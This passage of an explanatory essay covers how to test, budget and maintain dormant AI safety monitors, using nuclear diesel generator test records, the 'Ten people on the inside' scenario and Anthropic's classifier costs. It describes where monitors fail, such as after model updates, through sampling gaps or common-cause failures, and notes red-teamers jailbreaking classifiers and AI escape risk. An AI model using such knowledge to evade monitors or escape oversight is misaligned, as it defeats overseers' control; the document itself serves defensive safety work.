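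Somebody could also make the opposite mistake and delete a working shadow monitor. The delivery company DoorDash treats a flag as stale if the code still refers to it but nobody has changed it for 90 days, unless the flag is archived, retired or on a list of exceptions. The flag for a monitor that has been logging steadily for longer than that would meet this definition, even though the monitor runs on every request. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) similarly defines stale flags as those whose value hasn't changed for a long time, and treats the code behind them as dead.

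AI systems now do much of this cleanup. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested one such system on 50 stale flags at DoorDash. Engineers accepted its removals of 45 flags, 14 of them after minor corrections. It averaged $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per flag, while DoorDash estimates that an engineer would take one to two hours. An engineer confirms each flag's final value before the system starts, but may not know about the monitor. The team should therefore put the monitor's flag on the list of exceptions, with an expiry date so that the exception doesn't become permanent.

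Cheap removal also takes away the excuse that deleting a monitor is too much work. A team should delete a dormant monitor if any of these is true:

- Nobody on the current staff owns it.
- The team no longer runs it in shadow mode or replays prompts through it after model updates.
- It failed a drill, and nobody has repaired it by the next one.
- Another monitor now covers the same harm at least as well.
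- The date for a decision has passed, and the product manager can't name an event that would reopen the question.

Partial deletion is the most dangerous kind, and it happened at Knight, which had meant to delete Power Peg. In the five cases where DoorDash's system failed, it removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files. After deleting a monitor, the team should search every server for its code and check that nothing still sends its flag.

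Before deleting anything, the team should keep the records that aren't in version control: the labelled prompts, the threshold's target false-positive rate, the results of past drills and the product manager's reasons for saying no. If the lab changes its mind, these will probably save a successor more time than the old code would.

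## Test intervals for standby equipment: emergency diesel generators

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its core even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators must supply that electricity, and a US reactor typically has two or more of them. The generators stand idle for most of the year, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tries to start the engine. Operators have therefore long had to decide how often to test them. Faults in a dormant AI safety monitor can stay hidden in the same way, and decades of generator records show both the benefits of regular testing and the harm it can do.

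### How long a hidden fault lasts

Suppose hidden faults arrive at a rate of λ per day and staff test the device every τ days. Each test reveals any fault, and staff repair it at once. If λτ is small, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λτ. The fault is as likely to arrive early in the interval as late, so on average it lasts τ/2 days before the next test. The expected broken time per interval is therefore λτ × τ/2. Dividing by τ gives the unavailability, the share of time during which the device wouldn't work:

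unavailability ≈ λτ / 2

With one fault per 100 days on average (λ = 0.01) and a test every 10 days (τ = 10), the device is broken about λτ/2 = 5% of the time. The exact expression is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ), which gives 4.8%. The approximation gets worse as tests become rarer. For a test every 100 days, it gives 50%, while the true figure is 37%.

### The cheapest interval

Let c be the cost of a test and L the average loss per day of unavailability. If the device is needed on one day in 1,000 and its failure on that day would cost $1 million, L is $1,000. Tests and expected losses together cost

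cost per day = c/τ + Lλτ/2

The first term falls as tests become rarer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/τ² + Lλ/2, is zero:

best τ = √( 2c / (λL) )

With c = $500, λ = 0.01 per day and L = $1,000, the best interval is √(1,000/10), or 10 days. Tests and expected losses then come to $50 a day each. A team doesn't need to hit the optimum exactly, because testing every 5 or 20 days would raise the total only from $100 to $125 a day.

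### More failures, more tests

In the 1970s, emergency generators at US plants started on about 94% of attempts, according to the NRC's *Item B-56*, a history of the problem by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The goal for new plants was 99%. The NRC's *Periodic Testing of Diesel Generator Units Used as Onsite Electric Power Systems* (1977) advised plants to test each generator at least every 31 days, and more often if a reactor's generators had failed repeatedly:

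| Failures in the last 100 valid tests | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 31 days |
| 2 | 14 days |
| 3 | 7 days |
| 4 or more | 3 days |

The formula also gives a shorter interval when faults are more common, but the interval shrinks only with the square root of the fault rate. If four failures instead of one mean that faults arrive four times as often, the best interval falls from 31 days to about 15, whereas the guide cut its interval to 3 days.

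The schedule could also require more testing because of chance failures. Generators that exactly met the 99% goal would have a 26% chance of two or more failures in 100 tests, and the plant would then have to test them at least twice as often for no good reason.

Counting failures is also a slow way to detect a decline in reliability. Beckjord (1989), in *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study*, reported that it could take a year or more to detect a fall from 98% to 92%, and that the chance of detecting it was only 60%. A single generator with 92% reliability would pass all twelve monthly tests in a year 37% of the time.

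### Tests that wore out the engines

The early tests imitated the worst accident. Staff started a cold engine, brought it to full speed in 10 to 12 seconds and put it under full load within 30 to 45 seconds. In July 1984, the NRC told plants in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* that these cold fast starts were wearing the engines out prematurely, and asked how they would reduce the number of these starts. Plants could limit cold fast starts to one every 184 days. They still had to start the engine fast in the other monthly tests, but could warm and lubricate it first.

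Beckjord, who directed the NRC's research office, was summarising a Pacific Northwest Laboratories study of 1,984 generator failures from 1965 to 1984. Vibration, thermal shock and extreme loads caused 27% of the failures, more than any other group of causes. Fast starts were only part of that group, but they were the one source of wear that plants could largely avoid. Gustafson and Kotowski, in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, also blame a combination of fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long idleness.

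The laboratory recommended a gentler monthly test. The engine would take about 30 seconds to reach full speed, run for a few minutes without load, and take on its load over 5 to 30 minutes. Staff would then record about 50 readings, such as temperatures and pressures, three times. With roughly 150 readings a month instead of a single pass-or-fail result, they could often see a part deteriorating before it failed. The experts the laboratory consulted concluded that a slow start tested every component except possibly the relays that connect the loads in sequence, which staff could test separately.

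The NRC's rules moved in the same direction. According to an NRC memo, the draft of a new guide eliminated cold fast starts and reduced the extra tests after failures. The NRC issued that guide in July 1993 and withdrew the 1977 one. The NRC's *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators* (1994) then let plants drop the shorter intervals and stay at 31 days. In return, plants had to find the root cause of each failure and balance preventing failures against the time generators spend out of service for maintenance. The NRC's *Application and Testing of Safety-Related Diesel Generators in Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) lets staff start and load the engine at the manufacturer's recommended pace in monthly tests. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published for comment in June, would add guidance on gas turbines and other power sources.

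Over these decades the basic interval stayed at about a month, while the test became gentler and more informative. Running a monitor doesn't wear it out, but a test can leave a fault behind, as when Knight Capital forgot to remove its test data. If each test has a 1% chance of leaving a hidden fault, and the fault lasts until the next test, these faults leave the device broken 1% of the time, however often staff test it. Having a second person check the settings after each test can reduce that share.

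Beckjord also reported that generators failed more often after routine overhauls, and recommended taking an engine apart only when the readings or a fault justified it. Similarly, a team should probably refit a probe when a replay shows it has deteriorated, rather than at every release.

### The record since 1998

*System Study* (Ma, 2025) lists each year's failures of emergency diesel generators at US plants. From 1998 to 2024, the generators failed to start 301 times in about 113,000 attempts, or 0.27%, compared with about 6% in the 1970s. Definitions have changed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The gentler tests also don't account for the whole decline, because failures to start were already becoming less common as engineers found and fixed their causes.

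An emergency generator must carry its load after it starts. In 2024 the generators had 8 failures to start, 9 failures to take up and initially carry the load, and 6 failures later in a run. A test that only started the engine would have found 8 of these 23 faults. A monitor in shadow mode is like an engine running without its load, because it scores requests but never blocks them.

More than 95% of generator starts are tests, so regulators need to know whether tests predict what happens in an emergency. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, compared the two for 2003 to 2022:

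| Real emergencies | Failures expected from the overall record | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| 597 starts | 1.3 | 0 |
| 347 attempts to take up the load | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5,346 hours of further running | 6.3 | 4 |

The tests seem to be a good guide, although 597 starts are too few to rule out a somewhat higher failure rate in emergencies. If the true rate were 0.4%, about twice the expected rate, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no failures.

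The records also show that in 2024, testing and maintenance kept the average generator out of service for 1.4% of the time its reactor was running. The roughly 234 generators in the main emergency systems had 8 failures to start in a year, or one per generator every 29 years. Each generator started about once every 22 days, so by the formula, hidden starting faults made it unavailable for only about 0.1% of the time. If a test takes a device out of service for t days, c should therefore include a further L × t.

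### Testing after each update

A monitor's faults tend to arrive with model updates rather than at a steady rate. Claude Opus, for example, had releases on 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. A team that tested its monitor on the first of each month from May to October would have run six tests, two of them after a month with no release. If every release had broken the monitor, it would have been broken for a total of 36 days before the tests revealed the faults. Testing on each release day instead would have taken only four tests and cut the 36 days to almost nothing. A team that can test a new version before its release can avoid even that gap.

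Evenly spaced tests make sense when a fault is equally likely on any day, but if updates cause most faults, testing at each update is more useful. Relevant updates include changes to prompt templates and log formats, which the team may not hear about, so the safest option is to run the test automatically as part of the release process.

Some faults don't come from updates, such as an expired key or a change in what users ask, so the team still needs to test on a fixed schedule as well. If three-quarters of faults come from updates and the team tests after each one, λ for the remaining faults is a quarter of its old value. The best interval between scheduled tests then doubles, from 10 days to 20 in the earlier example. The NRC combined the two approaches in 1977, when it advised plants to start all of a reactor's generators at the same time after any modification that might have made them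 depend on each other, and at least every ten years.

### Four updates in a row

In Duan's experiments, a probe's accuracy fell sharply in about 43% of the tests on fine-tuned models. If each update independently spoiled a monitor with probability 0.43, the monitor's chance of surviving four updates would be 0.57⁴, or about 0.11. At the pace of the Opus releases, four updates take about seven months.

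The true figure could be much higher, because some monitors are sturdier than others. Suppose half of all monitors have a 10% risk of failing at each update and the other half have a 76% risk. The average risk at the first update is still 43%, but about 33% of the monitors would survive four updates, nearly all of them from the lower-risk half. Duan's failure rates varied widely by task. A monitor that has survived three updates is therefore more likely to survive the next one than a new monitor is.

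Small losses can also add up over successive updates, which would make a probe less likely to survive. Duan applied each update to the same original model, so the test didn't measure accumulated losses. A probe that lost 0.03 AUROC passed because the limit was 0.05, but three such losses in a row could total 0.09.

Monitors that watch the same model may also fail together. If an update has a 43% chance of spoiling each of three monitors, and the failures are independent, it will spoil all three only 8% of the time. If the same change in the model's activations spoils them all, the figure could be as high as 43%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* (Wierman, Rasmuson and Stockton, 2003) covers such failures in diesel generators at nuclear plants. A team that wants a reliable backup should choose monitors that work in different ways, such as a probe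 and a language model that reads the text.

### Continuous running as a very short interval

Average unavailability, λτ/2, shrinks towards zero as the test interval τ does. Shadow mode can come close to this limit because every request exercises the monitor, but only if someone checks the results often enough. If staff check the log and its planted prompts once a month, τ is 30 days however many requests the monitor scores.

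Shadow mode also tests only the parts that run. Suppose that 80% of faults affect the data feed or the scorer and 20% affect the action after a flag. Faults arrive at the same total rate as before, λ = 0.01 per day. The team checks the log daily and holds a drill of the action every 90 days:

- feed and scorer: 0.008 × 1/2 = 0.4% unavailable
- action: 0.002 × 90/2 = 9% unavailable

The monitor would fail to do its job about 9.4% of the time. Checking the log every hour would barely change this, but a drill every 30 days would cut it to 3.4%. If a drill costs $500 and L is $1,000, the formula gives a best interval of about 22 days.

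### The chance that the lab will want the monitor

A team can estimate λ from past updates and c from its own staff time and computing bills. L is much harder to estimate. A fault in a shelved monitor does no harm until the lab wants to use the monitor, so L is the chance that the lab will want it on a given day, multiplied by the loss if it is broken. That loss depends on how much notice the lab gives. With a month's notice the team can repair the monitor and little is lost, but after a serious incident the managers may want it that afternoon.

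The table assumes a loss of $100,000 if the monitor is broken when the lab needs it. A test again costs $500, and λ is 0.01 per day.

| Chance of a request within a year | L per day | Interval from the formula | Best interval, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $1,000 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 31% | $100 | 32 days | 36 days |
| 3.6% | $10 | 100 days | 168 days |
| 0.4% | $1 | 316 days | Never test |

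The formula fails in the last row because it assumes that λτ is small, and so always gives some interval. After a test and any repair, the monitor works for 1/λ days on average, here 100. A test is therefore worth at most 100 × L, which at $1 a day is $100, well below the cost of the test. In general, regular testing is worthwhile only if L is greater than λc. Here the limit is $5 a day, which corresponds to a chance of just under 2% that the lab will ask for the monitor within a year. Repair costs would raise the limit.

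The same reasoning applies to tests after updates. If a release comes every 60 days and breaks the monitor with probability 0.43, testing after each release keeps the monitor working for about 26 more days per release on average. That justifies a test cost of $500 if L is above about $19 a day, which corresponds to a 7% chance of a request within a year. If the chance is somewhat lower, the team could test after every second or third release.

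Few teams could say whether the chance, L, is 3% or 30%. Because the formula takes a square root, a tenfold error in L changes the interval in the table by only a factor of three to five. Near the limit, though, the same error can change whether the team should test at all. It may be easier to estimate the chance of a specific event, such as one a product manager has named as a reason to reconsider the monitor. The team should also revise L when circumstances change, for example when the lab trains a more capable model.

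Waiting for the chance to rise before testing is risky if it may rise suddenly, because with λ = 0.01, a monitor untested for a year is only about 3% likely to still work. The formula treats L as independent of the tests, but a manager may be more willing to adopt a monitor that passed a test last week than one that last worked a year ago. If so, testing is worth more than the table suggests.

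## A small safety team's budget for unused monitors

A small safety team can work out how often it should test a monitor, but colleagues control the computers, logs and serving code that the tests need. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, described a team in this position in his essay *Ten people on the inside* (28 January 2025).

### Ten people in a careless company

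In the scenario, ten employees of an AI company worry about catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The company talks about AI risk now and then but doesn't take this risk seriously. It is in a hurry, and staff can mostly go ahead with projects without asking. The ten have little political capital, so the most they can do is make it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

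Shlegeris contrasts this with a cautious developer, which might want the chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use to be below 1%, and below 5% even if the AI tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Ten people can't promise anything like that, but Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the danger substantially.

A small safety team's measures have to be cheap and very easy for colleagues to comply with. If a measure makes someone else's work harder, the company will roll it back. The team can still build complicated things for its own use. A monitor in shadow mode seems to fit these limits, since it changes no replies and the team can handle most of the complexity itself. The difficulty is the data feed, which usually runs through systems that other people maintain.

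### 3%, 1% or 0.3% of company compute

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, a figure that Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, had argued for and explained in the comments. If a company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1% of them, which suggests giving them 1% of the compute. Greenblatt raised the estimate because some of the team's projects, such as monitoring internal use, would seem reasonable to colleagues for other reasons too.

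Two commenters who work at AI companies thought 3% was far too high. Their replies appear in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* and *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, started from 1% and cut it to about 0.3% because safety teams need less compute than teams that build more capable models, and because the company presumably values their work less, or its other researchers would already be doing it. Shah would guess 1% for ten unusually well-chosen people.

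Hatfield-Dodds, of Anthropic, thought 3% of compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" safety team, a promise it later withdrew. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. If that means 5% of the 2023 total each year, the team's yearly share falls below 3% of OpenAI's compute once that compute has grown by more than two-thirds.

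All these figures are guesses about an imaginary company. Shah thought a team could do useful work even with 0.3%, and considered it a far more serious problem that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's workflow untouched. Hatfield-Dodds agreed. In a fast-moving company, engineers get something barely working and move on, so any later change has to justify the risk of breaking it.

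Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on experience at Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on AI the company uses internally. He did accept that some of them would need political skill that is unusual among safety researchers. Shah still held his view in December 2025, when he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that deciding what safety work to do was easier than carrying it out within a frontier company's competing constraints.

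The outages at Cloudflare and Google Cloud support Shah's point, because code that was supposed to change nothing still disrupted other people's systems.

### Monitoring after the fact

Shah allowed one likely exception, asynchronous monitoring of internal use, in which the monitor reads stored records after the AI has acted. Some colleagues would still have extra work, but probably not much. Such a monitor doesn't delay replies, and they still go out if the monitor crashes. It also can't block replies, so a team that later gets permission to block them will still have to connect the monitor to the serving code.

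*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* calls this kind of retroactive monitoring the minimum that people should ask of AI companies. OpenAI already does it for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and security investigators reviewed the alerts, many of which came from deliberate red-teaming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. A small team could run the same check on its own monitor.

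OpenAI chose to adopt its system, so the example shows that the method works in a large lab, but not that ten tolerated employees could set it up. A commenter on the essay listed several ways they might fail even at tasks that need few resources. The company might keep information within separate groups, so that each group would have to audit itself. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Or a small trusted circle might run the most advanced project in secret. Shah replied that information normally flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even without a deliberate policy. A monitor's owner might therefore not hear about a new log format.

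Shah also suggested combining the monitoring with analyses that the company finds useful. For example, the feed that supplies a safety monitor could also supply a weekly report on where coding agents get stuck. The engineers who read that report would notice if the feed broke and would have their own reason to get it fixed.

### The compute cost of one monitor

A monitor's compute cost depends on how expensive it is to run and how much of the traffic it reads. For a two-stage monitor like Anthropic's, the cost is

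cost = first stage on all traffic + (share escalated × second stage)

Figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are consistent with this formula. In Anthropic's earlier two-stage design, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that design takes 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final design uses a probe that takes almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so it takes about 0.055 units. That is a 7.9-fold saving, close to the roughly eightfold saving Anthropic reports.

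The next table applies the formula to four possible monitors. For illustration, the last column assumes that running the watched model takes 30% of the company's compute.

| Monitor | Share of the watched model's inference cost | Share of company compute |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large model on all traffic | 100% | 30% |
| Model at 5% of the cost, on all traffic | 5% | 1.5% |
| Same small model, on a 1% sample | 0.05% | 0.015% |
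| Probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic to the small model | about 0.28% | about 0.08% |

Inference cost is what the company spends on running the model for its users. The 3%, 1% and 0.3% in the comments are shares of all the company's compute, including training new models and running experiments. To compare a percentage of inference cost with these figures, one has to multiply it by the share of the company's compute that goes to running the watched model.

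If the watched model's inference takes 30% of company compute, a team with 0.3% of company compute can run monitors that use up to 1% as much compute as that inference. The probe with its second stage would use a little over a quarter of the team's budget. Running the small model on all traffic would take five times the budget, though a team with 3% of company compute could run it and have half its compute left. If the team watches only internal coding agents, and these take 2% of company compute, the small model would use 0.1% of company compute, so even the 0.3% team could monitor all of the agents' traffic.

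The 0.28% figure may be too low. Anthropic's own system seems to add about 0.8% to the cost of running Claude, which implies that the second stage costs roughly 15% as much as the main model, instead of 5%. At that rate, one monitor would use about 0.25% of company compute, nearly all that Shah expects a team to get.

The 100% row is also approximate. A monitor as large as the model that wrote the conversation costs less to run than that model if it reads the conversation and answers with one word, but it can cost more if it reasons at length. Rereading also raises the cost. A monitor that starts from the beginning after each of ten equally long turns reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 turns' worth of text instead of 10. Prompt caching, which stores the computation from earlier turns, avoids most of this repeated work.

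Sampling is the cheapest way to keep a monitor running. It still exercises the feed and the scorer, so it reveals most kinds of bit rot. But if a product has a million exchanges a day, a 1% sample contains 10,000, and at Anthropic's flag rate a precise measurement would take eleven weeks. The sample would also miss 99 of every 100 dangerous conversations, so it can't serve as an alarm. Planted test prompts need a rule that always includes them in the sample.

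A team can instead spend heavily on a small part of the traffic. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of checks that cost 100 times as much as an ordinary action but apply to only 0.1% of actions, which adds about 10% to the total. That is still far too much for the ten, but they could afford to have a model as large as the deployed one read only the 0.05% of exchanges that a monitor flags, which adds about 0.05% to the inference cost.

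A low price doesn't guarantee adoption, however. The idea of a safety budget assumes that a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety and will pick the measures that provide the most safety for the usefulness lost. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, June 2026), Shlegeris warns that developers don't necessarily choose this way. For example, a product manager who objects to blocking on principle won't change position because the monitor now costs a tenth as much.

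### Access that each option needs

Besides shadow mode, a team can replay stored prompts after each update, or shelve the monitor and rebuild it if the lab asks. The three options need very different access.

| | Shadow mode | Replay after updates | Shelve and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| User logs | All the time | Only to refresh the prompts | None until the rebuild |
| Internal states (for a probe) | From the production servers | From any copy of the model | None until the rebuild |
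| Serving code | Yes, unless the monitor reads stored logs | No | None until the rebuild |
| Privacy approval | For continuous scoring and for staff who read samples | For any prompts taken from users | A new application |
| Retention limits | Cap how far back the log goes | May force the team to delete prompts | May leave no history |
| Reviewers | Every week | After each update | Many at once |
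| On-call owner | Yes | No | Not until the rebuild |

A probe needs the least compute of the monitors but the most access, because it reads the model's internal activations. If the team can't attach a probe to the production servers, it has to run stored conversations through its own copy of the model to regenerate them. For a 1% sample, this could cost up to 1% of the inference bill, more than three times as much as the two-stage monitor in the cost table. In that case, a separate small model that reads stored text costs less and doesn't need the activations.

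Such a monitor can depend closely on the serving system, as Anthropic's probe does. The probe reads activations from every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. In training, its score is an average over the last 16 tokens, but Anthropic's engineers used a running average in production so that the server has to store only one number between tokens. Whoever maintains the serving system has to provide the activations and store that number for every conversation in progress.

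Privacy approval may take longer than the engineering. The reviewers will want to know who can read the flagged conversations, how long the team keeps them and whether customers have agreed to this. The team can request less access by storing only scores and counts and reading just a few conversations. It would then be able to notice that the flag rate had doubled, but not find out why.

Retention limits can also make a monitor harder to assess. Suppose the company deletes conversations after 30 days and releases a new model every 53 days, the average interval between the four Claude Opus releases of 2026. When a new model comes out, the team can't compare its traffic with conversations from before the previous release, because the company has already deleted those. Daily counts of flags and of items read contain no user text, so the company may let the team keep them longer.

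If a shadow monitor runs inside the serving system, someone has to be on call in case it fails at night. Ten people sharing the duty equally would each be on call about five weeks a year. Running the monitor on stored logs avoids most of this burden, since a broken batch job can wait until morning. A small team should probably start with stored logs, even if it hopes to block replies one day.

### The staff time behind a month of logs

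The best public evidence on labour is the list of contributions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It credits 14 of the paper's 29 authors with work on the infrastructure for the probe and the classifiers, and one more with monitoring the classifiers in live traffic. The probe had three core contributors, two of whom are among the 14. Connecting the system to Anthropic's servers therefore involved several times as many people as inventing the probe.

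The list doesn't give the hours each person worked. If each of the 14 spent two weeks, the total was about half a year of one person's work, and if each spent three months, it was three and a half years. They were also building a classifier for one of the world's busiest AI products, and it had to be able to interrupt a reply while Claude was writing it. A team that reads a 1% sample from stored logs would need far less work. But the list still suggests that budgeting only for the person who trains the monitor would be a mistake.

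This invented example compares the staff time the three options take. A lab that updates its model at the pace of the Opus releases has about seven updates a year. Suppose each check after an update takes one day, and reading the shadow log takes half a day a week. Drills of the monitor's action would take additional time.

| | Upkeep, staff days a year | Further staff days if the lab says yes | Weeks until the monitor can enforce |
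|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| Replay after updates | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| Shelve and rebuild | 0 | 40 | 12 |

If there is a 10% chance that the lab will ask for the monitor within a year, the expected staff time is 33.5 days for shadow mode, 9 for replay and 4 for shelving. Replay takes five more days than shelving and shortens the expected delay by 0.6 weeks, or about eight staff days for each week of delay avoided. Shadow mode takes 24.5 more days than replay and shortens the expected delay by only another half a week, or 49 staff days for each week avoided.

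At a 50% chance, replay takes less staff time than shelving (17 days against 20) and halves the expected delay. Shadow mode takes about seven more staff days for each further week of delay it avoids. On these figures, a team could justify shadow mode only if it were concerned about a serious harm or the lab were close to saying yes. The figures leave out the main benefit of live traffic, which lets the product manager see how many users the monitor would interrupt. If that evidence persuades the lab to say yes, shadow mode is worth more.

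People outside the company can reduce the team's work. Shlegeris expects that far more people concerned about these risks will be outside such a company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to do research that the ten insiders can use. Outsiders can write replay tools, improve methods for training probes and supply labelled attack prompts, but they can't give the team access to user logs.

### Rebuilding with AI coding agents

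Many engineers would now challenge the figure of 40 days for a rebuild. According to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). If an AI agent can rewrite the monitor in an afternoon, a team might as well delete it.

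The argument is strong for the code itself, because a feed, a scorer and a dashboard are routine software. An agent could write new ones for the current model instead of repairing versions made for an old one.

Writing code is only part of a rebuild, though. Suppose it accounts for 20 of the 40 staff days and 4 of the 12 weeks. If agents make it ten times faster, the work falls to 22 staff days, but the delay falls only to 8.4 weeks, because the other eight weeks don't depend on coding speed. The programmer apenwarr argued in March 2026 that most of the time needed to get anything done is spent waiting, that extra effort can't remove the waiting, and that people can't simply skip reviews.

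Getting permission mostly means waiting for people. An agent can fill in the privacy application, but someone with authority has to read it. The owners of the serving code have to accept the change, and they may be more careful if the request comes during an emergency. The agent also needs permission to handle user conversations. If the monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour by the same model that writes its code, a person should check the code closely, which uses up some of the time saved.

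Labels are easier to rebuild. Anthropic trained its probe on AI-generated conversations scored by another classifier, which worked about as well as using labels directly from the process that generated the conversations. About a quarter of the available training examples were enough, so a team could produce a new training set quickly. To measure how many attacks got through, however, Anthropic used about 7,000 exchanges written by human red-teamers whose attempts had never been used to train classifiers. A test set like that takes people and time to build, so a team that shelves a monitor should at least keep its test prompts.

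A company that has deleted its conversations may be unable to rebuild its traffic history, and collecting a month of live evidence takes a month, no matter how quickly the monitor's code is written. If the company has kept them, agents can run a new monitor over a year of conversations in days, much as Anthropic searched eleven months of contractor chats.

Coding agents also reduce the work of maintaining a monitor. An agent can run the replay after each release, report a changed log format and propose a repair, which might cut the seven days of upkeep to one or two. But a company that produces 45 times as much code per engineer probably changes its formats and templates more often, so unattended monitors would break sooner. Both effects favour automatic replay over leaving a monitor idle for a year.

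### Deadlines set from outside

Companies sometimes get only a few weeks' notice of safety deadlines. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

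The companies therefore had 28 days until the December deadline and 59 until the January one. On the invented figures above, a team with a monitor in shadow mode could have it enforcing by the December deadline. A team that had replayed prompts would be ready in mid-January. A team that started rebuilding a shelved monitor on 3 December, with agents writing the code, would finish at the very end of January. A team that started rebuilding when the companies signed in September could have finished before the new year, even without agents.

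As announced, neither deadline requires a company to switch on a particular monitor, and the announcement doesn't show which of the six companies have one ready. A company could meet the December deadline by appointing people. But a new safety team or auditor may soon ask what controls exist, and a monitor with a year of records would be easier to present than a plan to build a monitor.

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 is a better-documented case of a prepared safeguard. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of stricter measures in the company's safety policy, aimed partly at keeping people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the measures when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it hadn't established that it was.

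The classifiers were largely ready by then. Anthropic's researchers had published the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper nearly four months earlier. So Anthropic could release the model with the safeguard in place instead of choosing between a delay and an unprotected launch. The public evidence from before the activation is mainly attack tests and a replay of 5,000 stored conversations. It doesn't show whether the production version ran silently on live traffic first, how long the final integration took or how many people worked on it.

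Being ready also didn't make the classifiers hard to beat. When red-teamers later attacked a system with the same two-classifier design, they found four jailbreaks that got detailed answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours each.

The security half of ASL-3, which protects the model's weights from theft, looks less settled. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt pointed out that about a week before the activation, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 to withstand theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt doubted this because the company hadn't said how many employees could get such access. He also objected to weakening the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. A team that keeps a monitor ready for a deadline faces the same temptation to loosen its false-alarm and detection targets,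 and outsiders can judge the result only if the team wrote those targets down beforehand.
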